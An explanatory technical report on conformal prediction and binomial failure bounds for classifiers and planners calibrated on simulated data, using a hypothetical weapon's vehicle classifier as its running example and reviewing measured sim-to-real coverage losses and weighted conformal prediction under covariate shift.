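# Conformal and Distribution-Free Failure Bounds When Calibration Data Come from Simulation

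## How conformal prediction works and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a known error rate to a predictive model's output. An ordinary image classifier returns one label. With conformal prediction, it returns a set of labels that contains the true label at a rate the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. Statisticians call this rate the coverage. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began the work in the late 1990s, and machine learning researchers have adopted it widely in roughly the last ten years. Part of its appeal is that it is distribution-free, meaning that it works whatever the probability distribution of the data. It also treats the model as a black box, so the same guarantee applies to a simple formula and to a neural network that nobody can analyse.

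The guarantee comes from a calibration set, a batch of labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. It assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration examples and the cases met in use come from the same source. This assumption is hard to meet for weapons. A developer can simulate any number of labelled images of vehicles, but cannot collect labelled images from a future battle. Other fields have the same problem. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for engineers of autonomous systems, note that calibration data may exist only as simulation data, and that reality will always differ from even a photorealistic simulator, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

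In a hypothetical example, a classifier takes an image of a vehicle and assigns a probability to each of six labels: tank, self-propelled gun, armoured personnel carrier, military truck, civilian vehicle, and none of these. Its developer has 1,000 labelled images from a simulator that were not used in training, and wants sets of labels that contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

### From scores to a set of labels

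The usual version of the method is split conformal prediction, in which the developer splits the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the general procedure. For the vehicle classifier, it works as follows.

1. The developer runs the classifier on each of the 1,000 calibration images and computes a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the true label fits the classifier's output. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the image shows a truck and the classifier gave "truck" a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3.
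2. The developer sorts the 1,000 scores from smallest to largest.
3. The developer reads off a threshold. Write n for the number of calibration examples and α for the miscoverage level, the largest rate of missed truths that the user accepts (0.1 in the example). The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, the threshold is the 901st smallest score.
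4. For each new image, the system computes the score that every label would have if it were the true one, and keeps each label whose score is no larger than the threshold.

Suppose the 901st smallest score is 0.85. The set for a new image then contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives 0.55 to tank, 0.27 to self-propelled gun and less than 0.1 to everything else, the set is {tank, self-propelled gun}. If it gives 0.97 to tank for a clear image, the set is {tank}.

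The coverage guarantee holds even if the classifier is bad. A bad classifier gives low probabilities to true labels, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets, perhaps until they always contain all six labels. Such sets meet the 90% target but are useless. Likewise, any score gives valid coverage, but a poor one gives large sets. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, the most efficient sets on average come from a conformal predictor whose score is the inverse of the true probability of the label given the input. The score in the example, one minus the classifier's probability, ranks labels in the same order as the inverse of that probability, so it is about as good as any, to the extent that the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

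The calibration set also has a minimum size. With fewer than (1−α)/α examples, the position required in step 3 is past the end of the list of scores, so the prediction set must include every label to be valid. The minimum is 9 examples for α = 0.1 and 999 for α = 0.001. At α = 0.001, 1,000 images are therefore barely enough, and the threshold is the worst score in the calibration set.

### Why the set contains the truth 90% of the time

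The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Adding the score of the new image's true label to the 1,000 calibration scores gives 1,001 scores, which we assume for now are all different.

By step 4, the set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 901st smallest calibration score, or equivalently, when it is among the 901 smallest of all 1,001 scores. If the new score is below the 901st calibration score, at most 900 calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is at most 901. If it is above, at least 901 are smaller, so its rank is at least 902. So far this is arithmetic, and it holds for any 1,001 numbers, whatever their source.

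Then comes the one line with probability in it:

If the 1,001 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so the probability that its rank is at most 901 is 901/1,001, or about 0.9001.

For general n and α the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1). Rounding up never lowers the numerator and adds less than one to it, which gives the bounds on both sides:

> 1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

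In the example, coverage lies between 0.900 and 0.901. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound needs an extra term for the chance of a tie.

The method therefore uses exchangeability in only one step, but its whole guarantee depends on that step. A list of examples is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next, so exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence. It is still a strong requirement for a weapon. If all 1,001 images come from the same simulator, the last one is no more likely than any other to have the worst score. If the last one comes from a battlefield instead, the claim of equal chances is no longer justified.

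Let F_sim(t) be the share of simulated images whose true-label score is at most t, and let F_combat(t) be the same share for images met in combat. Calibration finds a threshold q at which F_sim(q) is about 0.9. Coverage in combat is F_combat(q), and without some further assumption the 1,000 simulated images carry no information about it. It could be 0.5, or it could be 0.97, above the 0.9 target, if the simulated images are harder to classify than the real ones. Experiments with real images have measured losses of coverage after calibration on simulated ones, but a developer who has only simulated data cannot compute the loss because F_combat is unknown.

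Tibshirani and colleagues look at the same fact another way, by treating the conformal set as the outcome of a statistical test. For each candidate label, the test checks whether the 1,000 calibration images plus the new image with that label look exchangeable, and the set keeps the labels for which the test does not reject. The test can reject because the label is wrong, or because the label is right but the image comes from a different source than the calibration images. The procedure cannot distinguish the two cases and drops the label in both.

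Even where exchangeability holds, the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one, which may give higher or lower coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution centred near the target, or tends to be higher than that distribution implies. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the distribution's standard deviation is about one percentage point, and the chance of a calibration set that gives coverage of 85% or less is under 0.7%. A developer who wants more certainty can raise the threshold. With a correction that Lindemann and colleagues describe, using the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. The guarantee is also an average over all the images the system will meet,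 so it does not establish coverage for smoky images alone or for a single engagement.

### Coverage and failure probability

Coverage measures how often prediction sets contain the true label. A commander or a safety board will usually want the failure probability instead, which is the chance that a defined failure occurs in one run or engagement drawn from stated conditions. A set can miss the true label without causing a failure, and a failure can occur even when the set contains the true label. If the vehicle is a self-propelled gun and the set contains only "tank", the set misses the true label, but an attack may still be what the commander wanted. If the vehicle is civilian and the set is {tank, civilian vehicle}, the set contains the true label, but whether serious harm follows depends on the rule that turns sets into actions.

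Coverage does imply a bound on failure if the system follows a suitable rule, such as attacking only when every label in the set is a legitimate target. The system can then attack a civilian vehicle only if the set misses the true label, which under exchangeability happens for at most a share α of images. At α = 0.1 this bound is very weak for such a failure, but it is valid and requires no analysis of the neural network.

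The same approach works for planners, which choose a route or a manoeuvre. Lindemann and colleagues describe a robot that must reach two locations and knows their positions only through noisy sensors. The nonconformity score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and calibration yields a threshold C that bounds both errors with 95% probability. The robot has to come within 0.6 units of each true position, so the planner aims to come within 0.6 − C of each sensed position. If both errors are at most C, the triangle inequality guarantees that a robot meeting this target is close enough to the true positions. Over 500 repetitions at each calibration size, the errors stayed within C in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Calibration and test data always came from the same distribution, so these results check the mathematics but don't test transfer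 from simulation.

A tester can also skip the sets and count failures. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat each complete run of a robot, from start to finish, as one example that either fails or succeeds. This is convenient because the steps within a run depend on one another, while separate runs need not. If the runs are independent and share the same failure probability p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, the one that governs repeated tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson bound, named after two statisticians, is then the largest p at which so few failures would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For zero failures in n runs the formula is short. The chance of a clean record is (1−p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

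> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000 this comes to 0.0998%, so 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A bound below 0.1% requires at least 2,995 runs without a failure. Engineers often approximate the bound as 3/n. A single failure among the 3,000 runs raises it to about 0.16%.

Confidence here is a property of the testing procedure, meaning that at most 5% of test campaigns conducted this way would produce a bound below the true rate. Other interval formulas are often simpler, but *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned control policies, rejects them because they understate the uncertainty when p is close to zero, the region that matters for safety. The binomial bound is also closely related to conformal prediction. Vincent and colleagues use tools from conformal prediction in their analysis, and the bound they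 derive for pass/fail outcomes matches the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.

The assumptions that Vincent and colleagues state are stricter than those of conformal prediction. The simulator must represent exactly the random behaviour that the robot will meet in execution, and the runs must be independent and identically distributed, not just exchangeable. If the simulator draws one weather setting at random and uses it for all 3,000 runs, the runs are exchangeable but not independent, and a clean record under clear skies provides little more evidence than a single draw of the weather. Selection can also invalidate the bound. If a developer tests 20 versions of a planner and certifies the best one, that version may have done well by chance. The standard correction divides the 5% error allowance among the 20 candidates, which doubles the bound after 3,000 clean runs to 0.2%.

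Many mistakes also come in degrees. A system that finds seven of the eight vehicles in an image has done better than one that finds two. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from missed truths to any loss that has a maximum value B and never grows as the prediction set grows. The developer takes the least cautious threshold at which (n × average calibration loss + B)/(n+1) is at most α, and the expected loss on the next example is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a missed truth and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.1, which allows 99 misses and again gives the 901st score. In a test on photographs of everyday objects, with 4,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the share of true classes missed averaged 9.96% over 1,000 random splits.

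Some military losses rise as prediction sets grow, such as the number of civilian vehicles that a system lists as possible targets. The original algorithm can fail badly when the loss does not shrink steadily as the sets grow. Two papers from 2026 loosen the requirement of a steadily shrinking loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its guarantee on stability, meaning that leaving one example out of the calibration hardly changes the resulting loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a calibration set that is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds, and covers some shifted data by weighting the examples.

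### Two ways in which combat can differ from simulation

Any distribution of labelled images is determined by how often each image occurs and which label is true given the image, and either can change between the simulator and the battlefield.

Covariate shift changes how often each kind of input appears, but not how labels depend on inputs. For example, combat may produce more smoke than the developer simulated, but a smoky image of a tank still shows a tank. Suppose that 5% of the simulated images contain smoke, and that at the calibrated threshold the prediction sets miss the true label on 8% of clear images and 48% of smoky ones. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 48% = 10%, as intended. If half the images in combat contain smoke, the miss rate rises to 28% and coverage falls to 72%, although the classifier performs exactly as before on each kind of image.

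Conditional shift is a change in the relation between image and label. Suppose the enemy sets out inflatable decoys that look like tanks. An image whose label was always "tank" in the simulator now sometimes has the label "none of these", but the classifier returns the same set because the pixels are the same. If a quarter of the apparent tanks are decoys and their sets do not include "none of these", the sets are wrong for that quarter, however clear the images are. A change in the mix of vehicles can also change the relation between image and label. If the simulator showed equal numbers of tanks and trucks and the enemy sends mostly trucks, a blurred shape that was equally likely to be either is now probably a truck.

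For a developer, the two kinds of shift differ mainly in whether unlabelled data can reveal them. Unlabelled images from a reconnaissance flight over the area can show that smoke is more common than in the simulator, but not that some of the tanks are made of rubber, because that information is in the labels. Real deployments probably involve both kinds of shift, and a simulator that draws heat signatures or shadows slightly wrong may cause some of each.

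What can still be promised about combat, when the calibration data come from a simulator, has five rival answers:

- Reweight the simulated data, counting each image in proportion to its likelihood ratio (how many times more likely it is in combat than in the simulator), which deals with covariate shift if someone can estimate the ratios.
- Assume a limit on the gap, called the radius, and widen the sets until they hold for every distribution within that distance of the simulated one.
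- Take the guarantee from live trials, meaning tests of the real system on a range, and use simulation only to make it tighter.
- Recalibrate in use, moving the threshold as outcomes come in, in exchange for a guarantee that concerns only the long-run average.
- Promise nothing, on the ground that without data from combat no number about combat has a warrant.

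## What guarantees calibrated in simulation lost on real images

Researchers have measured the loss of coverage in fields where labelled real images exist. All of these experiments come from laboratories or civilian applications, not combat. The most detailed ones concern a spacecraft estimating another spacecraft's pose (position and orientation) from a single camera image. Its developers have much the same problem as weapon developers. Hardly any labelled images from orbit exist, so they train and calibrate on rendered ones.

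The public dataset SPEED+ can be used to measure the gap directly. It combines 59,960 rendered images of the Tango satellite with 9,531 laboratory photographs of a mock-up in known poses. The Lightbox set contains 6,740 photographs taken in diffuse light like that reflected from Earth, and the Sunlamp set contains 2,791 taken under a direct lamp that causes glare and hard shadows.

### Coverage lost in estimating a spacecraft's pose

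Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, trained a neural network on the rendered images only. For each image, the network predicts where 11 fixed points on the satellite appear and attaches a probability to each predicted location. The nonconformity score of an image is

> s = max over k of p_k × d_k

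where p_k is the network's probability for point k and d_k is the distance between the predicted and the true location. One badly placed point is enough for a high score, and an error counts for more if the network gave the location a high probability. Calibration yields a threshold τ. In a new image, each point gets a disk of radius τ/p_k around its predicted location, and the prediction set consists of every pose that puts all 11 points inside their disks.

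When calibrated on rendered images with a 90% target, the sets contained the true pose for 80.4% of the Lightbox photographs and 66.0% of the Sunlamp ones. The table gives the results at three targets, in percent of photographs.

| Photographs | Target | True pose in set | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% (α = 0.1) | 80.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Lightbox | 80% (α = 0.2) | 31.2 | 27.5 | 41.3 |
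| Lightbox | 70% (α = 0.3) | 10.4 | 46.1 | 43.5 |
| Sunlamp | 90% (α = 0.1) | 66.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 |
| Sunlamp | 80% (α = 0.2) | 10.6 | 48.5 | 40.9 |
| Sunlamp | 70% (α = 0.3) | 1.5 | 72.4 | 26.0 |

A set is empty when no pose puts all 11 points inside their disks. The system can detect this and discard the estimate. In a silent failure, the set contains some poses but not the true one, and nothing in the output reveals the error. The equivalent for the vehicle classifier would be the set {tank} for an image of a civilian truck. A weapon that holds fire on empty sets would still attack the truck if its rule permits attack when every label in the set is a legitimate target.

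Coverage collapsed at the lower targets because a lower target sets a lower threshold, and many of the photographs' scores exceed it. The threshold that covers 70% of rendered images covers only 1.5% of the Sunlamp photographs, while the threshold that covers 95% of rendered images covers 96.8% of the photographs. So about 95% of the Sunlamp scores lie between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the rendered scores. The network is very accurate on most rendered images, which keeps the threshold tiny at a 70% target. In the example photographs that Chenni and colleagues show, the median disk at that target had a radius of less than 4 pixels, which is smaller than the typical error on photographs. At a 90% target, the median radius was about 11 pixels. The worst 5% of rendered images have higher scores than nearly all the photographs, so the threshold at α = 0.05 is high enough to cover them too.

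The success at α = 0.05 (96.6% on Lightbox and 96.8% on Sunlamp) is therefore poor evidence that the guarantee transfers, because it depended on the network doing very badly on a few rendered images. Without those failures, the threshold would have been lower, and coverage on the photographs probably would have been lower too. A developer with only rendered images could not have known which of the four targets would hold.

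### Calibrating on translated images

Chenni and colleagues then recovered most of the loss without any labelled photographs. They used image translation models, which learn from two unpaired collections of images to redraw an image from one in the style of the other. For each lighting condition, they trained two such models, CycleGAN and DUNIT, on rendered images and unlabelled photographs. They passed the rendered calibration images through these models and computed the threshold from the results, leaving the pose network unchanged. Translation changes textures and lighting but is meant to leave the satellite's outline in place, so the known pose remains the correct label.

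With a 90% target, calibrating on CycleGAN's images gave 93.6% coverage on the Lightbox photographs and 92.9% on the Sunlamp ones. DUNIT's results were within half a percentage point of CycleGAN's throughout. Silent failures fell to between 1.3% and 3.3% of photographs at the three targets in the table.

The repaired sets are much larger. At the 90% target, the median disk radius in the example photographs was between 86 and 111 pixels, about eight to ten times as large as before. The choice of target also has little effect on the error rate. On Lightbox, coverage was 92.1% at a 70% target and only 94.5% at a 95% target, where calibration on the original rendered images had achieved 96.6%. Chenni and colleagues suggest that the network fails so badly on a small fraction of photographs that the scores for those photographs exceed every threshold tried, while most other scores lie far below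 all the thresholds.

The method also needs unlabelled real images from the conditions of use. In the experiment, every photograph served as a test image, and the translation models had trained on photographs from the same sets, so they had already learned the look of the test images. Chenni and colleagues call this a favourable setting and warn that conditions absent from the training photographs could again reduce coverage. They also offer no formal guarantee. The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of scores on translated and real images, but measuring that distance requires labelled real images.

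Translation can correct differences in appearance but not conditional shift, which limits its use for a weapon. It works here because changing an image's appearance cannot change the satellite's pose. It would also work for a simulated tank in new weather, since the label "tank" stays correct. It would not help with the inflatable decoy, because translating a simulated tank into the style of real photographs gives another image labelled "tank".

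### The same photographs with a different estimator

*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) tested another estimator on the same photographs and found a far larger loss. Dolgov took ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs, and added output layers that predict the pose without locating points. He trained only the new layers in some versions and also the network's last stage in others. He trained each version with and without augmentation (random changes to the training images), repeating each run three times.

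The nonconformity score for orientation was the angle between the predicted and true orientations, so the prediction set is a cone containing every orientation within a fixed angle of the prediction. Dolgov calibrated each cone to 90% coverage on 1,000 rendered images that he had not used in training. The ranges below cover the three runs of each version.

| Version | Half-angle of cone | Coverage, new rendered images | Coverage, Lightbox | Coverage, Sunlamp |
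|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no augmentation | 124–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Frozen, augmentation | 136–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Last stage trained, no augmentation | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Last stage trained, augmentation | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

The cones achieved the guaranteed coverage on new rendered images, so the mathematics was sound and the move to photographs caused the loss. The frozen versions scored higher, but their cones contain 42–56% of all orientations, which is too wide for navigation. For the version with its last stage trained and no augmentation, restoring 90% coverage on Sunlamp would require widening the cone from about 29° to about 160°, which would include 78% of all orientations.

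The more accurate networks had lower coverage. Training the last stage reduced the average orientation error on Sunlamp from 114° to 88°, but coverage there fell from 53–59% to 9–13%. The error on rendered images fell much further, from 59° to 18°, and the calibrated cone shrank with it. Improving a model on simulated data can therefore make its prediction sets less reliable on real images, even while its predictions there improve.

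Position sets did no better, and their coverage fell with distance. For the same version, the sphere around the predicted position contained the true position for 58.4% of the nearest fifth of Sunlamp targets and 0.1% of the farthest fifth.

Several differences between the two studies probably explain the gap between 66% and 9–15% on Sunlamp. The most important is the estimators' accuracy on photographs. Chenni and colleagues report median orientation errors below 3°, while Dolgov's networks with a trained last stage had medians of 64–88° on Sunlamp. He describes his estimator as a diagnostic baseline, not a deployable navigator. The scores also differ. The disks of Chenni and colleagues widen when the network gives a location a low probability, so they can absorb some of the extra error, but Dolgov's cone has the same width for every image. The target coverage matters too. At a 70% target,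 Dolgov's better estimator covered only 1.5% of Sunlamp photographs. Neither study ran the other's estimator, so nobody has separated these causes.

Whatever the causes, the size of the loss depends on more than the simulator and the real scene. Both studies used the same simulator, satellite and photographs, but their losses differed. A tester who measures a ten-point loss for one target classifier cannot assume the same loss for another, or for the same classifier after retraining.

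### Guessing the gap in advance

Dolgov tried to prepare the network for harsh real light by varying the brightness and contrast of the training images, adding blur, noise and a soft patch of glare, and erasing random parts. With the last stage trained, this augmentation helped in the diffuse light of Lightbox, where the average error fell from 67° to 57° and every run improved by about 10°. Under the harsh Sunlamp, one run got worse and two got better, so the effect was no larger than the variation between runs.

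Dolgov attributes this to the changes being smooth, like diffuse light, whereas a direct lamp produces sharp highlights, hard shadows and saturated pixels. Pixel statistics partly support him, since the augmented images were unlike both sets of photographs but closer to Lightbox. However, removing the blur, noise and glare did not clearly help on Sunlamp, and in the frozen versions the augmentation helped Sunlamp more than Lightbox. The benefit therefore depended on the network as well as on the guessed image changes, and Dolgov needed labelled photographs to find out which way it went, which a developer preparing for combat would not have.

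He also tried using unlabelled photographs to update some of the network's internal statistics. This reduced the average error, but coverage rose only to 24–40% on Lightbox and 11–20% on Sunlamp. The cone's width was still set by calibration on rendered images. Chenni and colleagues used their unlabelled photographs to change the threshold, which may be why they recovered much more coverage.

*Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies software that identifies crystals from the pattern of X-rays they scatter. Conformal intervals with a 90% target, calibrated on synthetic data, covered 54.6% of one group of 97 real spectra and 81.1% of another group of 127. Recalibrating on real spectra brought coverage back close to the target. The team also trained a network to remove noise and background, which they expected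 might be the main differences between measured and simulated patterns. The network worked on simulated patterns but made no measurable difference on real ones. Correcting a small shift in the position of the peaks more than doubled the median match between measured patterns and the candidates retrieved for them.

### Terrain classification from Isaac Sim to a real arena

Calibration in simulation can fail in ways other than low coverage. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) studied two vision systems for search-and-rescue robots. It compared images of a disaster arena rendered in the robot simulator Isaac Sim with photographs of a physical version of the same arena.

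One system classifies small patches of ground as one of four terrains or as background. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.4% on simulated patches to 58.1% on real ones. After calibration on simulated patches, split conformal prediction gave 100% coverage on the real patches at every target level, because every prediction set contained all five labels. Weighted conformal prediction, which reweights the calibration examples, gave the same result.

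The cause was the classifier's extreme confidence. The score in this experiment adds up the classifier's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, so it cannot exceed 1. The classifier puts nearly all its probability on a single label even when that label is wrong, and 87% of the calibration scores were within a ten-millionth of 1. The threshold therefore came out at 1, and every label passed. The same thing happened on the simulated test patches, so it did not depend on a gap between simulated and real images.

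Argüello Ron and colleagues also tried softening the probabilities before calibration. With a 90% target, this gave coverage of 86.2% on simulated patches and 93.0% on real ones, but the success was weak because the average set contained about four of the five labels. Adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold as true labels arrive, reached 90.7% on the real patches with sets averaging 3.5 labels. It only works where true labels are available.

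Their other system is a segmenter, which marks the regions of an image that belong to each kind of terrain or object. On simulated images it labelled 6.0% of pixels, and 54.0% of the labelled pixels that could be scored were correct. On real images it labelled only 1.0% of pixels, and 98.5% of the scored ones were correct. Accuracy alone does not show how much less the segmenter labelled on real images. Similarly, a target detector that missed most vehicles could look accurate in a trial if the testers scored only the vehicles it reported.

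The evidence is thin, coming from one arena and test sets of 52 simulated and 72 real images. The thousands of patches cut from these images are not independent. When Argüello Ron and colleagues accounted for this dependence, the terrain classifier's slight loss of accuracy and slight growth in overconfidence were no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Other measured cases, including one that held

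Some transfers from simulation to the real world succeed. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calibrated a four-legged robot's obstacle detector in a simulator so that the robot would avoid collisions in at least 85% of new rooms. With the same threshold, the robot was safe in 90% of trials across 30 real arrangements of chairs.

Calibration added a large margin, 0.73 metres, to the predicted boxes around the chairs, although the robot could shrink the blocked area as it moved and saw more. Another calibration method, which averaged errors over the robot's positions instead of covering all of them, added only 0.02 metres, and the robot collided with a chair in half of its trials. That method had also missed its target in simulation, so the move to real rooms does not explain its failure. The first method had three unsafe runs out of 30, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 24%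 on the failure probability at 95% confidence. The result is therefore consistent with the promised 15% but does not establish it.

*ELLIPSE* (2026) predicts waypoints for a robot, with a 90% prediction set around each. Calibrating it on clean demonstrations of the task gave the smallest sets and the worst coverage in deployment. Calibrating the same model on artificially varied data raised coverage considerably, but only by making the sets much larger, as translation did for the spacecraft. In *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025), calibrating on generated images alone gave too little coverage for some classes of real images and too much for others. With the vehicle classifier, the same problem could leave coverage far too low for one type of vehicle while overall coverage looked acceptable.

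There is less evidence from driving and aviation. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) trained its detectors on synthetic images of runways, but its test set mixes synthetic and real images, so the results do not show how much of the guarantee is lost on real ones. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) used only simulation data and states that it cannot guarantee validity on real roads without empirical tests. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) presents a method that lets a robot arm decline to act, but had not yet tried it on a real robot. It describes the transfer of its simulated force thresholds as the central open question.

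*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, recommends checking uncertainty intervals against physical measurements for coverage and for how informative they are. It suggests conformal prediction on paired runs of the same scenario in the simulator and on the road, but leaves open how to calibrate it when test cases depend on one another or conditions change.

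## Reweighting simulated data to match combat conditions

Most of the experiments above mixed several differences between simulated and real images, so their losses of coverage have no single cause. If the simulator and the battlefield differ only in how often each condition occurs, and the developer knows by how much, weighted conformal prediction restores the full coverage guarantee. It uses the same model and calibration images but weights each image by its likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of its conditions in combat divided by their frequency in simulation.

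*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. Its theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any model, any nonconformity score and any number of calibration examples, as ordinary conformal prediction does. The theorem replaces exchangeability with the assumptions that the only change is covariate shift and that the likelihood ratio is known. An error that multiplies every ratio by the same constant is harmless, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

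### Weights in the smoke example

Suppose 90% of simulated images are clear and 10% contain smoke, while in combat 40% are clear and 60% contain smoke. Each image's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for a clear image and 0.6/0.1, or 6, for a smoky one.

Suppose also that at some threshold the vehicle classifier's sets miss the true label on 2% of clear images and 20% of smoky ones. The overall miss rates are then

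> simulator: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%
>
> combat: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

A developer who tries this threshold on 1,000 simulated images will count about 38 misses, 18 clear and 20 smoky, and conclude that it easily meets a 10% limit. With the weights, the misses add up to 18 × 0.44 + 20 × 6 = 128 out of a total weight of 1,000 for all the images, which gives the combat figure of 12.8% without any images from combat.

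Weighted calibration uses this count to set the threshold. For a new image x with weight w(x), each calibration image i receives the share

> p_i = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x))

and the new image receives the share w(x) divided by the same total. The method sorts the calibration scores and adds up their shares, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n+1) and the result is the ordinary threshold.

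For a smoky new image, the total weight is 1,006. At α = 0.1, the new image and the calibration images above the threshold may have a combined weight of at most 100.6. The new image accounts for 6, leaving 94.6 for the calibration images, so the 128 units of missed weight exceed the limit. The threshold has to rise until only 14 or 15 of the 100 smoky images are above it. Ordinary calibration allows 99 misses of any kind, so it would choose a lower threshold than the one that gave 3.8%, and miss more than 12.8% of labels in combat.

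The method assigns the new image's share of the total weight to an infinite score, the worst case, because the image's true label and score are unknown. Without this step, the guarantee fails even without a distribution shift. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the case of ten equally weighted calibration examples and a 90% target. Without the step, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, and coverage would be 9/11, or about 82%.

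The share at infinity matters most when calibration images are few. With 50 images in the simulator's proportions, 45 clear and 5 smoky, the total calibration weight is 50. A smoky test image then puts 6/56, or 10.7%, of the total weight at infinity. The calibration images hold less than the required 90%, so the threshold is infinite and the set must contain every label. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the threshold is infinite if and only if the calibration examples' shares add up to less than 1 − α. A finite threshold for a smoky image requires at least 54 calibration images in these proportions, compared with 9 in ordinary conformal prediction.

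### Why weighted exchangeability is enough

The ordinary proof assumes that each of the n+1 scores is equally likely to belong to the new image. Under covariate shift this is false, because a smoky image is more likely than a clear one to be the image from combat.

A two-image example shows how the weights correct for this. One image is clear and the other smoky, and one came from the simulator and the other from combat. The probability of drawing a clear image from the simulator and a smoky one from combat is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The odds that the smoky image came from combat are therefore 13.5 to 1, which equals the ratio of the smoky image's weight (6) to the clear image's weight (about 0.44).

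The same argument works for n+1 images. The probability that image i came from combat and all the others from the simulator equals w(x_i) times the simulator's probability of producing all n+1 images. The second factor is the same for every i, so it cancels. The label probabilities also cancel, because labels depend on the images the same way in both settings. The chance that image i is the one from combat is therefore its share of the total weight, so the new image's score is at most the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

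Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. Examples are weighted exchangeable if their joint probability density is the product of one weight function per example and a factor that does not depend on their order. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which all the weight functions are constant. Independent draws from different distributions are also weighted exchangeable, provided the calibration distribution can produce every case that occurs in use. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the weighted method has no general upper bound on coverage, because one image with a large weight can raise the threshold substantially.

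Tibshirani et al. (2019) tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, each described by five variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data with known probabilities and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. With a 90% target, on average, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted data and the weighted method covered 90.8%.

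### What the weights cost

Weighting makes some images count for much more than others, so the threshold depends on fewer images. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

> (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 900 clear images each have a weight of about 0.44, and the other 100 each have a weight of 6. The effective number of examples among the 1,000 simulated images is therefore 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²), or about 265. In the airfoil experiment, the weighted method's coverage varied between calibration sets almost exactly as much as the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction with the effective number of examples.

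The effective sample size formula can give too high or too low a figure because it ignores which examples are missed. Pournaderi derived the variance of coverage across large calibration sets and compared three shifts with the same effective sample size. The variances differed by a factor of about two, depending on whether the heavily weighted examples had large or small scores. In the smoke example, if the corrected threshold misses 15.6% of smoky images and 1.6% of clear ones, the combat miss rate is 10%, and most of the misses are on heavily weighted images. Pournaderi's formula then gives a standard deviation of coverage of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for 1,000 unweighted images. By that measure, the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 185 unweighted ones, not the 265 given by the effective sample size formula.

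Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, bounded how far coverage can fall below its target for the one calibration set a developer has. Their main bound grows with the largest weight and contains a constant of unknown value, so a developer cannot use it to certify a system.

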